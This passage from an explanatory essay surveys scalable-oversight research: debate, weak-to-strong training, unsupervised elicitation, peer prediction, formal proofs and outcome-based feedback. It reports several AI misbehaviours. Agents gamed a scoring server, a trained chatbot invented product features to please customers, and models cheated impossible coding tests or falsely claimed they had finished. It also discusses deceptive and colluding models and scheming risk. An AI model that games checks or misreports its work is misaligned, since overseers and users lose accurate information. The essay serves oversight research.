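| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gains in the first row and the last two are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. In those three pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards a bad answer.

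In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written, for example by working through the input that was supposed to break a program. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had verified fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge mostly summarised what the two sides had written.

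Leaving out the rebuttals that followed the critic's opening made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings the verdicts with and without them agreed 94–99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help, at least on code, so the gain came from having an independent critic look for faults. For a developer who only needs a label, a single critique seems to be as useful as a full debate, with less computation. The experiment didn't test whether rebuttals are useful when the debaters themselves are being trained.

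In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect adopting the critic's verdict, so the critic's accuracy limited its own. Elasky and colleagues sensibly advise developers to check beforehand that their critic scores higher than their judge, but this requires questions with known answers. On claims that nobody can check, a developer would have to assume that the critic is still more accurate. The two conditions also rest on only five pairings, so they are closer to a good hypothesis than a rule.

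### A wider gap

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well oversight works as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. Models played four oversight games, including debate and a hunt for hidden backdoors in code, and the study measured their ability with Elo, the chess rating system. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given Elo gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen model got stronger.

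An obvious response is to avoid large gaps by building a chain, in which each model supervises one that is only slightly stronger. The risks then add up. If each link holds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, a chain of five holds 59% of the time. (Another option, training a strong model directly on a weaker one's labels, does without the critics and debaters.)

A gap in ability matters less when the answer is easy to check. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles and still benefited from a critic, presumably because anyone can test a proposed rule on the puzzle's example grids. Research is rarely that easy to check. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) are studying AI judges that look for sabotage in AI safety research, and they report in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate brought little or no benefit over a lone judge.

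### Rewinding the model

Debate also needs at least one debater who argues for the truth, and developers most need oversight when they can't count on having one. A method that Guan and colleagues published in October 2026 drops this assumption. It relies on developers being able to save a model's state and later restore it, which they couldn't do with a human witness.

Their example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the report by reading all the records, but that is a lot of work for one training label. Suppose the conclusion depends on 10,000 small questions, such as whether an invoice matches a delivery. The check then goes roughly as follows:

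1. The model fixes its answers to all 10,000 questions, and the steps that lead from them to its conclusion.
2. A program checks those steps with a technique from cryptography that reads only a small part of them.
3. The program picks some of the small questions at random, asks the model for its answers, and compares them with an expert's.

A dishonest model might tailor each answer to the program's earlier questions. To prevent this, before each question the program restores the model to its state at the end of the first step, so the model doesn't remember the earlier questions.

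The method works if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share ε of the answers changed. A false conclusion then needs more than that share of false answers, and the chance that t random checks miss all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^t.

If ε is 5%, a judge who makes 60 checks will miss a false conclusion less than 5% of the time, whether there are 10,000 small questions or 10 million.

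Robustness is hard to achieve in the company's case, however, because one bribe is enough to break the law. If the conclusion depends on a single payment, the expert has to check nearly all 10,000 answers to be reasonably sure of finding the false one. Guan and colleagues limit their result to robust conclusions because earlier work had proved that no efficient check exists for arbitrary computations of this kind. The method would suit a question like whether most of the company's invoices are in order, but an expert could answer that by sampling invoices without the model. It is most useful when the small answers need a lot of further processing to yield a conclusion.

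The researchers' experiment has the same limitation, as they point out. The checker had to decide whether a majority of up to 67 million small judgements about a picture of a digit favoured a particular digit, and needed only about 80 checks. But it could have estimated the majority just as well without help by sampling about 80 judgements. The experiment shows that the method runs and how much work it takes, but not whether it would be useful for real oversight.

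The guarantee also fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the program doesn't rewind, which matters for agents with access to files or the internet. And the expert has to be able to answer the small questions. Rewinding solves the problem of having too many pages to read, but it doesn't help if one of those pages is beyond anyone's understanding.

### What can still go wrong in a debate

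Two copies of one model have learned from the same texts, including the same misconceptions. If both share a false belief, neither will argue for the truth, and approval from ten such critics is much weaker evidence than ten independent checks. Even a debater that has the right answer may do better by defending the one the judge already believes. Supporters of debate hope that the truth has an advantage, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and the opponent only has to refute one. Whether this advantage outweighs the judge's prejudice is an empirical question, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that the prejudice can be strong when the judge expects the model to be right.

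A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a long argument. If an argument has a thousand plausible steps and one is wrong, the honest debater may be able to tell that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. It can then only insist that there is one, and a dishonest debater would insist on the same thing against a sound argument. A judge who checks one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

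This problem undermines the earlier example of six rounds leading to one small claim, which assumed that the challenger could always choose well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a newer form of debate, prover-estimator debate (2025), to reduce the risk. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues doesn't show how serious the problem is in practice, because nobody had trained their models to win debates, so nothing had pushed the models towards arguments of this kind.

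Replacing the human judge with an AI model introduces other biases. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favoured longer answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position. Better models may still have some of these biases. Epoch AI reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that leading models preferred their own output to better work by people.

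This is worrying for a developer who uses an AI judge to compare a model's answer with an expert's, since the judge may favour the model's answer because it sounds AI-written. Debate might be less affected, because when both sides are copies of one model, a preference for AI writing favours neither. The judge could still prefer the longer speech.

### Whether it could ever be enough

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence (80,000 Hours interview). In August 2026 he spent 90 minutes on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for decades. gustaf (2026) published the exchange as *Transcript*. Each man began by listing beliefs he thought the other would reject, and the other held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky's first was that neither current human institutions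 nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, which means aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Experiments with freelancers or puzzles can't settle that, because it concerns models that don't exist yet and institutions that would have to get the method right. Irving does expect conditions to change sharply as models pass human ability. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it. Afterwards, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. An individual can reach that point much earlier than humanity as a whole. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes on each surgery question reached it with a model from 2023.

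## Can a strong model be trained from weak labels or none?

Even when nobody can supply correct labels, a strong model may already represent which answers are right. Training then only has to get the model to use that knowledge, which researchers call *elicitation*. Labels don't have to be nearly as good for elicitation as for teaching the model something new. Similarly, someone with shaky French can get a native speaker to switch to French with one clumsy sentence, and the native speaker won't copy the mistakes.

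A strong model might copy the mistakes in weak labels, though, because training rewards agreement with the labels. The danger comes from mistakes that follow a pattern the model can learn, like those of the engineer who missed faults in long files.

### What a weak teacher can bring out

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens in practice. They had no model that knew more than people, so they put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. This is *weak-to-strong supervision*. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The measure of success is

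performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 0.5. A result of 1 would still leave the student with one question in five wrong.

The strongest student was GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. On 22 sets of language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, and about a quarter with the smallest teacher. The researchers then added a term to the training that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about a quarter to nearly 80%. The method assumes that the student's confident predictions are right, and on some tasks it had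 no effect or made the results worse.

The results were poor on the task that matters most for RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT reply a person preferred, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not represent this comparison prominently. Further training on the same conversations, with the ratings removed, raised this share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Results on chess puzzles were in between, with students recovering almost none of the gap when trained by the smallest teachers and over 40% when trained by teachers close to their own strength.

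Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they were copying some of the errors. Larger students copied less, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers. Language models are trained to predict what people write, not what a small model will say, so human mistakes may be much easier to copy, and a student that copied them would be an evaluation simulator.

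The tasks may also have been too familiar, because GPT-4 had probably read similar questions and answers online. An experiment with images partly addresses this worry. The student had learned from pictures without labels, so it can't have seen the answers before, but it still recovered about 40–60% of the gap from a weak teacher's labels.

### Nine agents and a score

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic reported giving the same problem to AI agents. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a pair of small Qwen models, which had to predict which of two chat replies was better. Their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, since the agents worked 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. The agents' best method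 also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47). Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

The technical report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explains several of the methods. One of them treats each label from the teacher as evidence and weighs it against the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the teacher picks B, and the method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is then

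(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the method corrects the teacher's label to A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the figure would be 31% and the label would stay.

The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and data. The method improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They think the untrained model's predictions were not confident enough to correct many labels. In the example, a student that gave A only 52% would end up at 42% and repeat the teacher's mistake. They tried only one simple way of getting these predictions from the model, so a better one might have helped.

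The agents' other advantage is harder to reproduce. They never had the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels and returned the performance gap recovered. In effect, they were using the test to choose their methods. Some also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. For uncheckable claims, no server could return such a score, because nobody knows the student's accuracy or the ceiling. A developer would have to choose a method on questions with known answers and trust it on the rest. The disappointing result on Sonnet 4 suggests that a method may not even work on a different model and different data.

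In a later study, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the improvements held on tests it hadn't used. Claude again had a score to improve, and Anthropic questions whether the tests measure the right things.

### Labels that fit together

A developer can also do without the teacher and look for answers that are consistent with one another. Collin Burns had proposed a way to do this in 2022, with other colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method presents a claim to the model twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's internal activity each time. A probe, which is a simple formula that reads this activity, turns the two recordings into probabilities p₁ and p₂. Training adjusts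 the probe to minimise

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

But 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In experiments, researchers usually pick whichever direction fits the correct labels better. A developer could choose the direction using a few claims that people can check, provided that the same direction holds for claims they can't check.

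Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency among a model's labels for many different questions. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier study in which training made wrong answers more convincing.) They search for the set of labels with the highest score on

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two. To measure mutual predictability, they hide one label at a time, ask the model how probable it is given all the others, and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. A contradiction is, for example, marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

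The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, assigns it the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises and may keep it even if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can also revisit and correct earlier labels, so a bad start does only moderate harm.

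Wen, Ankner and colleagues then trained or prompted Llama models with the resulting labels and compared them with models that had learned from other labels.

| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
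| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | Crowdworkers' | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. They reran the method on files with the correct labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. The last row is the most interesting for uncheckable claims, because people labeled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly. Their labels would have been poor training data, and the model did better without them.

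They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the result shows only that the assistant's replies looked good by the company's normal standard.

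### Why consistent answers can be false

Logical consistency does little to identify the correct labels. For 20 unrelated claims, each paired with its denial, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to call one of each pair true without contradiction, and only one of them is right. Finding the right one must therefore depend mostly on mutual predictability, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues also think accounts for most of their method's success.

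Mutual predictability favours labels that all follow one idea the model already has. That idea could be truth, but it could also be what a physician in 1600 would have said. On questions about the four humours, labels that followed the old theory would predict one another very well. Labels that followed a typical rater's opinion might too.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the developer's standard was not the one that comes naturally. They pretended to like poems about the sun, so the better poem in each pair was the one that contained the word "sun", but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, as expected, because the model had no information about this preference. But the search would still have returned a coherent set of labels, with no sign that they followed a different standard from the developer's.

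According to the mathematical account in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind work when what a model learned in its first round of training is a good approximation of the process that produced the data. This condition evidently held on the test about misconceptions, presumably because the training text included corrections as well as the misconceptions. When everything written about a subject contains the same mistake, the most coherent labels will contain it too.

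The remaining errors may also be hard to remove. Wen, Ankner and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as the model's own but had randomly placed errors. The model's own labels gave better results. They suspect these labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, the errors in the model's labels fit that understanding too, and a longer search for coherence would be unlikely to correct them.

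### Three harder tests

The standard test sets may make training from weak labels or none look easier than it is. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built test sets with three complications that they expect in real use. They tried probes and prompting methods that need no labels. They also tried *easy-to-hard generalisation*, or training on questions that people can check in the hope that good behaviour carries over to harder ones. Correct labels on the easy questions don't guarantee that it will, as the story of the diamond showed. The easy questions in this study were extremely easy. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then had it judge statements on other subjects.

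The methods can pick up another feature instead of truth if that feature is more prominent. The researchers took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model. In another test, the prompt asked whether statements from a political fact-checking site were accurate, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The only exception was a type of ensemble, which combines many probes, and it didn't do as well on another set of texts.

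Unbalanced data are another problem. A developer looking for rare failures will mostly have examples in which nothing went wrong, and can't know the exact share. On a dataset with rare failures, where 99% or all of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 on discrimination. The easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on comparing numbers instead, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. It is surprising that this training helps at all, and the drop with the smaller model makes the probe hard to rely on. Results on maths were less predictable. Probes trained only on wrong solutions did about as well as usual, or better, while probes trained only on right ones did much worse.

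The last complication is that some questions have no correct answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, on which a good method should be undecided, but all the methods were about as confident on politics as on maths. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that one prompting method ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. Those labels are coherent, and a user who shared those politics might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

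No method was reliable on all three complications. Using several probes together, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions, helped only sometimes. The models were fairly old, some of the data were artificial, and the study left out methods that retrain the whole model, including weak-to-strong supervision. It also tested a related method that needs less compute instead of the search by Wen, Ankner and colleagues itself. So some existing method might do better.

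More seriously, a developer might never find out that the probes were measuring the wrong thing. Canavan and colleagues could see that the probes were sorting by politics because they had the correct labels. A developer using the same probes to look for wrongdoing that people can't recognise would have no such labels, and the scores would look just as orderly if they measured something else. Even the researchers' own probes relied a little on correct labels, which the researchers used to choose the part of the network that the probes read.

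### A second model's surprise

Another model can provide a signal that doesn't depend on the first model's confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and measure how surprising a second model finds the answer. The measure is

surprise = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens).

The surprise is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every token 1%. The second model only has to read the answer, which takes much less compute than writing its own.

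On MMLU, the broad exam, this signal separated right from wrong answers with an average discrimination of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be stronger than the first. Pairs of same-sized models from different companies did very well, probably because they made different mistakes. A stronger second model helped more on trivia questions, where it needs to have learned the fact. Having the second model also solve the problem and then comparing the two answers worked much better on school maths (0.90 against 0.62), but it takes more computation.

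The method assumes that the second model's predictions are a better guide to the truth than the first model's. This fails when both models have learned the same misconception, because the second then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. A developer who kept only the answers the second model rated likely would discard the true ones. For one pair of models with almost the same accuracy on trivia, the method's discrimination fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty still gave 0.85. Gorbett and Jana checked finished answers and didn't train a model on the signal. Training on it could make the problem worse by teaching the first model to write whatever the second rates as likely.

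### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is a method from economics for getting people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The idea is that someone who knows more can often predict the mistakes of someone who knows less, but not the other way round.

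In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The answer is four, because going around the large circle adds a turn, but most people say three. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and the people who set it got the answer wrong. Somebody who knows the answer can guess that others will say three, but those who say three rarely expect anybody to say four.

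In the version for language models, several models answer a question and a small model, called the expert, tries to predict each answer from each of the others. Call the model under assessment Alice and another one Bob. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer),

averaged over all the Bobs. If the expert gives Bob's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading Alice's, Alice earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If Alice's answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 10%, Alice loses 0.69.

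To test this as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. It regained most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and couldn't have answered most of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. But the scored answers came from four copies of one model, and only one copy had been told to deceive.

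Another test showed that this majority matters. The honest models scored higher than the deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A much smaller expert was better at scoring the honest models higher, except in some cases with three deceptive models. The method also gave good results when the models came from different companies, so it isn't just counting similar answers.

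The scores track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the more accurate models tended to get lower scores. The choice of expert also matters, so Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out several experts on questions with known answers, which again requires labels.

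A theorem shows that if all the models start from the same expectations about what the others will answer, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives the models higher scores. The theorem extends approximately to models with different expectations if the pool is large and varied enough. It doesn't cover models that deceive together. If every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert learned to expect this, their answers would predict one another just as well as before, so the scores would be the same.

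Shared errors are a more ordinary version of the same problem, since they need no deception. Under the theorem, a model earns a reward for honestly reporting what it believes, even if every model in the pool believes the same falsehood. A model that knew better might still earn something if its explanation helped the expert see why the others were wrong, as with the rolling circle, but this would be hard for a very small expert.

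The reward disappears for knowledge unrelated to anyone else's answer. If only Alice has a piece of information, reporting it can't help the expert predict Bob's answer, so Alice earns nothing for it. A model that had discovered something new would be in this position. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the pool so large and diverse that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information, though they say they aren't satisfied with this solution.

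## Which new claims can be checked by proof, experiment or later events?

Under peer prediction, a model gets no reward for reporting a discovery that nobody else has made. But a claim can be new to everyone and still be easy to check. If you forget the code to your bicycle lock, you can still test any code a friend suggests. The friend's confidence doesn't affect the result, because the lock opens only with the right code.

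The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial function must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches volume at each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* describes a counterexample that Alpöge found with a language model in 2026. It is a function in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed. The counterexample fits in a single social media post, and anyone who knows calculus can check it by computing the determinant and evaluating the function at those inputs.

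### Proofs that a computer checks

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, is much harder to check by hand. The conjecture concerns how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. Hirsch asked whether the number of flat sides minus the number of dimensions is always enough. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three edges are always enough. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that needs about 5% more than Hirsch's number. The polynomial version is the weaker claim that some polynomial in the number of sides and the number of dimensions is always enough. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading a public collaboration that tried and failed to settle it in 2010.

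The polynomial Hirsch conjecture has been disproved. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polyhedron in the disproof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure he got from an AI model. Nobody could list that polyhedron's corners and count the edges between them, so the claim rests entirely on the proof. Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, believed the claim without reading the proof because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

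A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Lean rejects the proof unless every step follows from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. Fluent writing might lead a rater to accept a gap in an argument, but it has no effect on Lean.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more). A Lean version can look right but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof and people would think they had proved something harder.

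Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-written definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult definitions. The statement of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture should be easier to check, because corners and edges are elementary ideas.

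Sometimes the formal statement differs from the original. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.) One of these papers settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, none of which had Lean code.

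Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, and Lean has had a soundness bug, which is a flaw that can let a false proof through. But Lean is a much better authority than a rater's impression, and it reduces how much people have to read. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Without Lean, mathematicians would have to check every line of hundreds of papers, each of which a model can write in an afternoon.

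### Experiments and their cost

A laboratory can test whether a protein will bind to its target, but no proof can show it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, also published on 24 November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) showed binding, with at least one success for each target.

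Specialised models had supplied the designs' amino acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing, so all 322 designs tested had already passed a screening program. Training that rewarded designs for passing the program would have rewarded the 287 that showed no binding as well as the 35 that bound.

A success rate of 11% can still be useful. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. RFdiffusion, a model built specially for protein design, reached 19% in its original paper, though that figure comes from a separate experiment. GPT-6.2 did much better when it only had to rewrite the binding parts of existing nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 sequences (70%) showed binding.

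OpenAI also used a cheaper, computer-scored test of whether a design has the requested shape. Its newest internal model's designs passed 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But the lab hasn't tested those designs, and the 287 failures show that designs can pass a computer check and still fail in the lab. The lab test is limited too, because a protein that binds to its target in a dish may still be useless or harmful as a medicine, and finding that out takes further experiments.

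Testing ideas takes longer than having them, so as AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, more of them may wait to be tested. If a laboratory can run 50 tests a month and a model generates 500 suggested experiments, someone has to choose which 50 to run, and that choice may again depend on which suggestions sound best.

### Asking again after the outcome

Some claims can be checked only when somebody acts on them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tried collecting feedback after the outcome instead of straight after the conversation. They simulated the outcomes to avoid waiting for real ones.

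Their setting was an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's instructions list each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared the service at two shops. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each chatbot they trained. They also measured how well the customer really did: 1 for a product with the feature, −1 for one without it, and 0 for buying nothing. (If price mattered too, a suitable product scored less the more the customer overpaid.)

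When the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot said that two of them did, and the customer bought one. When the customer gave feedback after learning what they had bought, the chatbot said that none of the three was suitable.

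Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific. Each person interacted with one of the two chatbots, whose replies the researchers had generated in advance, and gave one rating before learning the outcome and another afterward.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
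| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the problem with immediate feedback. Those ratings alone would give a developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, although the other one made things up in 80% of the scenarios and the honest one in none. But there were only ten scenarios, and the chatbots were small models that are now old.

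The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can raise the customer's hopes of 8K resolution, but it can't change the television's features. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, since the chatbot can't influence its errors. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. In the shop, the program could look up each product's features, but a simulation of a new medicine's side effects would have to predict them. If it had learned the same misconception as the chatbot, it would confirm the chatbot's advice.

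Outcomes also reveal little about advice that stops people from acting. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. If a chatbot had falsely told them that no television had 8K resolution, they would not have found out. A patient who declines a treatment on a chatbot's advice may likewise never find out that it would have helped.

### Training on automatic checks

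If a program can check an answer, it can also supply the reward for training. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each result with the known solution or runs the code against tests. A common method, the GRPO mentioned earlier, then calculates for each answer

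advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Now suppose that a third program is wrong but passes the tests. All three then have an advantage of 1.29, and training reinforces the faulty program just as strongly as the correct ones.

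*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to extend this training to open-ended work such as essays and long tasks for agents. Developers write grading checklists, called rubrics, and have an AI judge score each answer against them. Other methods reward a model for being certain, or for giving the same answer several times. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

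A checklist for judging answers about whether two medicines are safe together might cover whether the answer explains what each one does, mentions side effects, cites a source and suggests asking a pharmacist. An AI judge can check all four quickly and fairly reliably. But an answer that wrongly calls the combination safe, and cites a source that doesn't support that claim, can still get full marks. Adding the item "the answer is correct" would only leave the judge with the original question. So checklists are good at catching omissions, but reward hacking returns wherever an answer can meet every item without being true.

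A model may try to cheat even automatic tests when it can't solve the problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Both companies have since released newer models, and impossible tasks are an extreme case because a model can't earn the reward honestly.

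### AI systems that do safety research

Developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this could go badly wrong even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything. In the plan they consider, AI agents and people together estimate the probability that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that model, which then joins the research on its successor.

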